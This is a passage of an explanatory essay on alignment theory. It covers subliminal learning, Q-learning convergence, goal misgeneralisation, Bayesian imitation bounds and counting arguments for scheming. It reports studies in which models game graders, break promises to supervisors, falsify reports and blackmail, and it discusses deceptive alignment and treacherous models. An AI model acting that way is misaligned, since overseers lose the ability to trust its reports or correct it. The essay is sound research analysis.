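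Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. Cloud and colleagues also ran full training, including an experiment on handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated that experiment 100 times. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, starting from the same weights, saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

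Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the theorem's mechanism was responsible. On 78% of steps, copying the teacher also pushed the student towards better digit recognition, though the two directions were almost at right angles. When they removed the part of each step that the two directions shared, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. In this small network, the effect that the theorem proves for one step evidently persisted through training.

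Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once the teacher moved too far from the starting point. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in photographs of clothing, then had students copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A narrow, fully connected student made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher, but small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none of it.

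For language models, the explanation is less settled. Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns from the teacher. They found that plain SGD failed to transfer the trait, even though the theorem is about plain gradient steps. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred it with plain SGD at a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing.

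Tang and colleagues also tested the assumption of a shared starting point. They trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. With small language models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student began as the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points, though the largest increase was 61 points. The effect can therefore occur without the shared starting point that the theorem assumes, so a developer who builds the student from a different model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

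## Check whether training arrives where a convergence theorem points

The theorem about subliminal learning covers a single training step, whereas convergence theorems describe what a learning process approaches if it runs forever. Pessimists argue that reinforcement learning converges to behaviour that maximises reward, so a capable system will want reward. Optimists argue that an ideal imitator converges to the human it imitates, so a good imitator will be as safe as that human. Both arguments need a premise about how closely real training resembles the process in the theorem.

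### What Q-learning converges to

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent corrects one entry:

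new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·(best entry for the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount on future rewards and α is the step size. Suppose an entry is 4, the reward is 1 and the highest entry for the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate of the total discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.6.

The course notes *Q-Learning* state the convergence theorem. With probability 1, the table approaches the true optimal values if three conditions hold:

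- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the third condition. Their sum is infinite, so an entry can recover from any bad starting value, and the sum of their squares is finite, so random fluctuations die out. An agent that always picks the action with the highest entry in the finished table earns the highest possible expected reward.

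No large AI system meets these conditions. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, so a language model cannot visit each state even once. Engineers therefore replace the table with a network, and correcting the network's output for one state also changes its output for others. With such approximations, Q-learning can diverge, and its estimates can grow without limit.

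The second condition can fail in tiny problems too. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 10. The entries for both doors start at 0, and the agent always picks the door with the higher entry. If it happens to open the door with the reward of 1 first, that door's entry rises above 0, and the agent never opens the other.

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that these methods reach the optimal policy when the policy is a table. For neural networks, which may not be able to represent the optimal policy, the paper proves weaker guarantees. These depend on how well the network can approximate what it needs, how accurate its estimates are and how thoroughly the agent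 explores.

### From earning reward to wanting it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement-learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He expected a more intelligent system of this kind to wirehead, or seize control of the signal instead of doing its task, and he called the approach unpromising.

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, disputed this picture in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. In policy-gradient training, reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the computations behind an action. If a robot gets reward for binning trash, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which need not include any thought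 about reward.

Turner argues that the convergence theorems don't support Bostrom's argument because their exploration condition requires the agent to try every action. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to take it. But people can decline to try the drug, and a capable agent can likewise decline to try wireheading. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

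Bostrom's conclusion could still be true without the theorem's support. If a coding model edits a test file a few times and earns reward for it, training will reinforce that behavior, even if the model hasn't tried every action.

Even if training reached the optimum, the theorem would not establish what goal the system had learned. The optimal policy in the theorem is a table of actions, and a table that sends a robot to the bin contains no desire for reward or for clean floors. The theorem also assumes that the agent has already tried every action in every state, so it does not cover new situations. A real system constantly meets states it never saw in training, and many goals could produce the same optimal behaviour on the states it did see. Turner points out that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also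 selects for reaching red objects.

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "optimise". The training algorithm pushes the policy towards higher reward, but the policy may or may not pursue reward itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs either way. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans explicitly to maximise its reward signal, would wirehead. Applying that conclusion to trained networks requires the further premise that they resemble AIXI.

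### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed the second gap in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

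An agent running right will get some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

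More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. This remedy works if developers know which two goals they need to separate. The coin was easy to identify, but listing every goal that fits a general assistant's training is harder.

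These agents are counterexamples to the inference from "trained on reward" to "wants reward". They also contradict the optimistic assumption that a correct reward function produces the intended goal, because their reward function was correct. But the agents were small networks with no information about how they were trained. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so reward itself is one of the goals it could learn.

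### Evidence that models seek reward

In a later memo, Turner claimed that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. By 2025, researchers had many examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program.

Turner replied that these examples show specification gaming rather than reward optimisation. A model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended solution to the task as scored. A reward optimiser would pursue the reward signal itself, and might overwrite the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never modified its own reward function, even after training that nudged it towards doing so.

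The distinction is sound, but it makes Turner's claim hard to test, since a model that seeks reward and one that has learned a set of tricks can produce the same code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

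They wrote thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. Then each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and complete a coding task that required it. The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training:

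| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty thus depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Results were similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, and for harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. The model's average tendency across 14 coding evaluations to side with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law rose during training, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

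The method also identified models with a known history of cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. When the documents reversed the grader's preference between two ways of writing a loop, the original model's choices shifted towards that preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

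This is good evidence against the broad form of Turner's claim, because the o3 checkpoints did adjust their behaviour to what they believed would earn reward. It does not settle the narrow form, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal. Their promise-breaking model also completed its task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. Turner has proposed a stricter test, which requires a system trained in the standard way to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in diverse settings, and to try to influence the reward signal itself.

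In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But the researchers chose this example by hand, and their trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent would not think about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce such thoughts. Turner now says this overlooked pretraining, which teaches language models the concept of reward before that training begins. Since 2022, experiments have strengthened the case that training produces reward-seeking, but the convergence theorem supports it no more than before.

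### An argument with its assumptions listed

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a more careful pessimistic argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number measuring how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two goals: raising the number on the box, or raising the number that the camera sees. It could find out which one earns reward by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward and then keep people from interfering, with catastrophic results. In plain terms, the argument assumes that:

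1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. Its inductive bias does not strongly favour the intended goal over the goal of controlling the signal.
4. An experiment to tell the two goals apart costs little, whichever is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.
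6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones at any game that it is possible to win.

Turner objects to the second assumption, because a policy that binned trash in training may keep binning it without planning experiments to learn what its reward depends on. The coin experiment is relevant to the third, because its agents were strongly biased towards one of the goals that fitted their training, and that goal was neither the coin nor the reward signal. The o3 results suggest that a language model's bias against goals involving the grader can be weak, at least in coding tasks.

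### A Bayesian imitator's error budget

The optimistic argument starts from a learner that imitates a person by Bayesian inference. The learner has a list of candidate models of the person, each with a prior weight. It predicts the person's next action by taking the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, and after each action it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted that action well.

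Suppose one candidate, P, is exactly right and has prior weight w. The average, M, includes w·P, so it gives any sequence of actions x a probability of at least w·P(x). Therefore

ln[P(x)/M(x)] ≤ ln(1/w)

If we measure the error at each step by the KL divergence between the person's true probabilities and the imitator's, the expected value of the left-hand side is the total expected prediction error. This total is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the process runs. If the right model has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the total is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats (units of natural logarithm). Over a billion actions, that is less than a millionth of a nat per action, so the predictions must become almost perfect on average.

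The bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. If the imitator assigns 1% probability to something the person is certain to do, the error is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A bound of 693 nats allows about 150 such errors, and they could all occur in the tenth year.

For example, suppose the imitator has two candidate models. The right one has a weight of 1%. The other has a weight of 99% and predicts the same actions until a certain day, when it predicts a disastrous one. Years of perfect data before that day leave the weights unchanged, because both candidates predict the data equally well. On that day, the imitator gives the disastrous action a probability of 99%. Its error is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which is the total error the theorem allows. The theorem therefore holds even though anyone who had put the imitator in charge of something important would face a 99% chance of disaster.

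*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, addresses this problem. It gives finite error bounds for an imitator that cannot undo its mistakes because its world never resets. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is its chance of asking the person what to do. In the two-candidate example, each action has a probability of zero under one model or the other, so the imitator always asks on the critical day. This safeguard works as long as the right model stays in the set. If that model's prior weight is tiny, the set must be very inclusive, and the imitator may have to ask often.

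The right model also has to be on the list of candidates, an assumption called realisability. If the best candidate is only close to the right model, the bound grows by that candidate's total error. An error of 0.001 nats per action adds 10,000 nats over 10 million actions, and the total keeps growing with every further action.

### Whether a trained network resembles the Bayesian learner

In an online discussion of this work, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, objected that practical training does not keep a list of models. SGD is a local search that ends at one network, which Hubinger compared to choosing the single most probable model. In the two-candidate example, the most probable model is the treacherous one. A Bayesian learner has both models and can detect that they disagree, but someone who has only the treacherous network has nothing to compare it with.

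Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning and alignment, replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, because it has to learn a rich class of problems from a reasonable amount of data. She suggested training several networks from different random starting points to get a set of plausible models. Hubinger expected such networks to be highly correlated, so they might all share the same fault. Mingard and colleagues give Kosoy some support, having found in experiments that small networks trained with SGD behave much like samples from a Bayesian posterior. But if the treacherous model has 99% of the posterior, there is a 90% chance that ten independent samples will all miss the right one.

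Kosoy also proposed training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a prior and rewarding it for predicting only when it can be confident. If the real world is a draw from the same prior, the predictor's inputs don't distinguish training from deployment, so it cannot hold off misbehaving until deployment. Hubinger answered that any competitive system will see real data, such as internet text, and can infer from it whether it is in training or deployment. Kosoy replied that this was an objection to the realisability assumption, not to the comparison between networks and Bayesian learners. Hubinger agreed that this was true on Kosoy's definition of realisability, but doubted that the assumption was useful in practice.

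Cohen concluded instead that neural networks lack the error bounds that make the Bayesian imitator safe, so algorithms with such bounds might be better building blocks. This approach avoids the bridge premise by changing the system, as cryptographers do. It would help only if developers adopted those algorithms, and the most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks.

### The argument that imitation is safe anyway

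Cohen and Hutter later defended imitation without relying on the Bayesian bound in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would use it to allow extinction. An AI that did so would be imitating humans extremely poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They then rebut six opposing arguments.

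One of them, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, concerns the treacherous candidate in a Bayesian learner. A very broad list of models might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere generate the data and slip in a well-timed mistake to gain influence over our world. Christiano considers this possible, and it could matter if the model were simple enough to have a high weight. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model that samples directly from whatever distribution the beings use is simpler. Nobody has calculated how much simpler, but if leaving out the beings saved 20 bits, and each bit halves the prior weight, the treacherous model would start with about a millionth of the other model's weight.

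Another is Hubinger's concern about deceptive alignment, which here means scheming by a goal-directed part of the network. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a part has no reason to believe its choices affect anything beyond the current computation, because it has never observed such an effect. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of another part that does the imitating. That job takes no intelligence, so they expect training to replace the goal-directed part with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

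Both replies are claims about inductive bias and need evidence from trained networks. The opening argument also moves from good imitation in general to good imitation at every important moment, but a good average score, like a PAC-Bayes bound, cannot rule out a rare failure.

Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only systems that learn purely by imitation. Cohen and Hutter say that other types of AI worry them, and they accept that reinforcement learners choose actions to maximise reward rather than to do what people want. Most leading language models first learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning. The o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with their grader during that second stage.

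## Check how a counting argument counts

Unlike arguments from convergence, counting arguments seem to need no theory of where training leads. The reasoning is that if schemers far outnumber honest systems among the AI systems that could do well in training, training will probably produce a schemer. But the ratio of schemers to honest systems differs enormously depending on whether one counts functions, parameter settings, computer programs or goals.

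### Carlsmith's two arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it realises that doing well in training will help it gain power later. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers, so other things being equal, SGD should select one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

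He does not rely on it because it can fail in the same way as arguing that cars must be very hard to build because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. That argument leaves out how strongly the builder selects among arrangements. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the possibilities. Then 100 steps' worth of pressure against scheming would cancel the advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. But a step that improves a schemer and an honest model equally does not count toward those 100.

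Carlsmith also doubts that individual models are the right things to treat as equally likely. Suppose a city has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob is equally likely to visit each restaurant, he has a 91% chance of eating Chinese food. If he is equally likely to prefer each cuisine, the chance is 50%.

Carlsmith does give weight to the "hazy" version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them. The number of goals still matters, since Carlsmith would not give the same weight to a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of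 scheming if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation.

### Counting functions and measuring parameters

A very small network shows how much the choice of measure matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b are independent random numbers, uniform between −1 and 1. There are 16 ways to assign an output to each of the four possible inputs, so counting functions gives each a share of 1/16, or 3/48. Their shares of the parameter volume are very different:

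| Function | Share of functions | Share of parameter volume |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3/48 | 13/48 |
| Always 1 | 3/48 | 13/48 |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 3/48 | 1/48 |
| The opposite of AND | 3/48 | 1/48 |
| XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) | 3/48 | 0 |
| The opposite of XOR | 3/48 | 0 |
| Each of the other ten | 3/48 | 2/48 |

The function is "always 0" only when the four sums b, b + w₁, b + w₂ and b + w₁ + w₂ are all zero or less. If c = −b, then c must lie between 0 and 1. Both weights must lie between −1 and c, which gives a square of area (1 + c)². The condition w₁ + w₂ ≤ c cuts off a corner of area c²/2. Adding up the remaining area over all c from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 13/6. The whole parameter space has a volume of 8, so "always 0" takes up 13/48 of it.

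XOR has no volume. It requires b ≤ 0, b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the output for two 1s is 1, but XOR requires 0.

Now suppose the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all have the label 0 in the training data. Only "always 0" and AND fit, and they differ on the unseen input 11. Counting functions gives each a probability of 1/2, while measuring parameter volume gives odds of 13 to 1 for "always 0". Those odds also depend on the parameter ranges. If the weights range from −10 to 10 and the bias still ranges from −1 to 1, the odds become 661 to 1.

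Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure rather than a count. He adds that a real computer has finitely many parameter settings, which could be counted. Counting them is still a choice of measure. In the standard number formats, about half of all the numbers a computer can store lie between −1 and 1, so giving each stored number equal weight is very different from giving equal intervals equal weight. There is also no standard list of goals to count. "Staples" is one goal, or several if steel staples and copper staples count separately.

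### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope show that the same form of argument can lead to a false conclusion. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits (fits its training data but fails on new data) can do anything on new inputs. By this argument, there are "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should select one.

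Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from questions to answers. The training set had 992 questions, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly. Averaged over those functions, the chance of a right answer to a new question is 1 in 19,999. Yet the trained network could add numbers it had not seen. If it resembled the networks in the minefield experiment, it could also have represented functions that fit the training set but fail on new questions.

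The parody refutes any argument that gives equal weight to every function that fits the data. That equal weighting is the same average used in the no-free-lunch theorem, under which nothing can learn. The parody is less damaging to an argument that weights the functions differently. Nearly all the functions that fail at addition are patternless and have no short description, whereas people who worry about schemers usually think a schemer can be simple.

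### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. They mention a standard counterexample, Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we know nothing else about their sizes. Applying the principle to side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's sides are at most 50 centimetres. Such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square metre and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic metre, so applying the principle to area instead gives a probability of 1/4, and applying it to volume gives 1/8.

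Belrose and Pope point out that dice and coins, which seem to support the principle, are designed to be fair. Even a die's possible orientations are not all equally likely, since it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which might rescue the argument about scheming. If a "goal slot" drove an AI's behaviour, one could be indifferent about the contents of the slot but not about the behaviour, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope answer that a separate slot is an inefficient design that training is unlikely to produce. In their view, goals are mostly a way of describing patterns of behaviour.

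They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not be the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner that gets many possible plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With more plans to choose from, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning an operating room and never operating, but they do not expect it to blackmail the hospital. Their argument is plausible for a system that only filters plans from another model, but less so for one that generates its own.

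Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, such as when a person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for an AI that had goals only in a loose sense. He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would give each resident a probability of around 1 in 1,000, and rejecting the principle does not explain why that seems reasonable.

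### Hubinger's reply and Turner's answer

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger made a well-known counting argument that named three kinds of well-behaved model after figures from Christianity. Christ wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who stands for the schemer, behaves well out of self-interest. Hubinger argued that there is only one way to be Christ, several ways to be Luther, and far more ways to be Pascal.

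In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound but denied ever doing it. He said his arguments had always been about parameter settings or programs, and he argued that counting those favors simple rules. A program that draws a straight line stays correct however many comments or pieces of unused code one adds, so there are a huge number of ways to write it.

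Suppose every program is a file of 1,000 bits. If a general rule takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ files contain it. If memorising the training data takes 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ files in total do that, whatever they do on new inputs. Files with the general rule are 2⁵⁰⁰ times as common, so this count correctly predicts generalisation.

The Solomonoff prior makes the idea precise. It is the distribution you get by running an idealised computer on a program chosen by coin flips. A particular program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so functions with short programs get most of the weight. Hubinger used this prior to explain his objection to the parody. He did not claim that it describes neural networks accurately, or that he had proved deception is likely.

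Turner still objected in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He noted that Hubinger thought nobody understands parameter space well enough to count over it, so an argument about parameter settings could not yet support a conclusion. Turner called the Solomonoff prior irrelevant, and weaker even than a count of functions, which at least relates to networks. A commenter on the essay quoted an exchange after Hubinger's talk, in which Hubinger was asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters. He said that he usually meant either the weights or the function over all inputs, and that the two correspond closely. They don't in the two-input network, where "always 0" and AND have equal odds if we count functions but 13-to-1 odds if we count weights.

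Turner is right that nobody has done the count over parameters. Calling the Solomonoff prior "irrelevant" is too strong, since experiments show that networks do favour functions with short descriptions. But a rough resemblance between the prior and what networks favour is not enough when the result depends on a few dozen bits. As Skalse's copying example showed, a function with a very short program can still be hard for a network to learn.

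One of the essay's authors suggested a measure that researchers can already calculate, the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. Hubinger said he liked exactly this kind of counting argument, but that it is hard to get from such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. The author had seen no counting argument of that kind.

### Ignorance before the evidence

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument as a way to reason when we know little about SGD's inductive biases. Before anyone had trained a network, he said, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though networks turned out to generalise.

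He returned to Bob, whose city now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob played golf last week, although cinemas were far more common, but that is little evidence about where he will eat. To use the success of deep learning as evidence against scheming, one would have to name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way in training and in testing is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both, and a preference for simplicity might even favour schemers.

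A critical review posted under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* distinguishes uncertainty about how deep learning works from randomness in deep learning itself. If people fully understood training, they might predict its result with confidence. The reviewer regards a count as a reasonable starting point until then. Deep learning was predicted to overfit but didn't, because decades of research had selected it for generalising well.

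Someone made a similar objection in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. Early networks presumably often overfitted, and people then found training methods that avoid it. Nobody has yet found such methods for scheming, so the success with overfitting wouldn't justify dismissing the concern in advance.

This objection has some force. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* found that common additions to plain SGD can help a network generalise well from a starting point that would otherwise lead to bad generalisation. Overfitting is also easy to detect, because a network that overfits does badly on held-out examples. But researchers could not use an ordinary test score to select against a schemer, because it would try to do well on any test it recognised. The objection explains how a bad prediction could have been a sensible one, but it does not make the count any more accurate.

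### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that advanced AI will have unintended goals of some kind, whether or not it schemes. On the book's website, they say an AI might pursue goals its developers never meant to give it because "there are many ways to perform well in training." For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours.

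Training on human text makes human concepts more likely to feature in an AI's goals. On the website's page about training on human data, they reply that a target can become "astronomically more likely" and still be out of reach. The arithmetic is correct, since odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ improved by a factor of 10⁵⁰ are still only 1 in 10⁵⁰. But the starting odds depend on the measure, and nobody has shown that they are anywhere near that low.

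Some of their evidence does not involve counting. They note that humans evolved under selection for reproduction, yet people don't rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites cases of blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Such cases show that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but not that most possible outcomes of training are bad.

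Later comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discussed the book's answer. One commenter asked why "many ways to perform well" would not equally rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in other languages after learning to follow them in English. The commenter also cited the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, although countless strange rules also fitted those levels. Someone replied that unwanted generalisations vastly outweigh wanted ones under any reasonable prior for the network, but gave no calculation.

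In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "The goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. The shorter specification leaves more bits free, and nearly all ways of filling them give an unwanted goal. A capable schemer could have any of these goals and still behave well in training. One reviewer, who had rated the essay highly for its parody, lowered the rating sharply after reading his argument.

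Byrnes's version openly assumes an AI that is already able and inclined to scheme for whatever goal it has. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if that kind of scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, though perhaps only very slightly.

The choice of measure came up again in a forum exchange in May 2026. One participant argued that, of all the parameter settings of a gigantic network that would give a superintelligent AI, only a vanishingly small fraction would give a friendly one. Another answered that, of all the DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The second participant agreed that counting should have some influence on people's estimates, but said it should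 have less influence the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

### What a repaired argument would have to show

Turner proposed the right question in his essay: what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, and what volume does not? Among the parameter settings that do well in training, the odds of scheming are

(number of schemer goals ÷ number of other goals) × (average volume per schemer goal ÷ average volume per other goal)

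The strict argument estimates only the first ratio and treats the second as 1. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many schemer goals, but each takes 100 more bits of parameters to implement on average, the two ratios cancel and the odds are even. With both ratios included, dividing the goals more finely doesn't change the odds, because splitting a goal in two also splits its volume.

The volumes must come from the distribution that developers start from. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model rather than a random network, so most of parameter space may be out of reach. The argument also depends on the premise that training selects solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, which experiments so far support only for small networks with clean labels. Proponents must show that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because training might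 keep changing a schemer's goals even when it behaves well. Finally, the same method should predict, as the parody did not, that a network trained on 992 sums will learn to add.

Nobody has done this, so the strict argument gives little reason to expect scheming, but that doesn't mean scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope conclude that its probability is "perhaps 0.1% or less", but rejecting indifference doesn't justify that number or any other. A low estimate needs evidence that training disfavours schemers, and their two brief reasons, about low-frequency functions and shallow ensembles, provide little. The parody also doesn't address the arguments Carlsmith discusses about the path that training takes, such as the possibility that a model acquires a long-term goal early and then learns that scheming would serve it.

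Turner limited his claim to models that go through pretraining and light reinforcement learning from human feedback. One commenter on his essay agreed that such training probably would not produce a schemer, but put the chance at about 5% rather than 0.1%. Another asked about training a capable AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learns to pursue goals in a wide range of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default.

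## Check the step from optimal policies to trained systems

Nobody has measured how much of parameter space leads to scheming, but researchers have proved related theorems about how many reward functions favour seeking power. The theorems build on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may all pursue the same things, such as money or staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. People cite the theorems as evidence that advanced AI will seek power over humanity. But the best-known ones describe optimal policies, which earn the highest possible expected reward, whereas companies deploy trained systems.

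### Two actions and three outcomes

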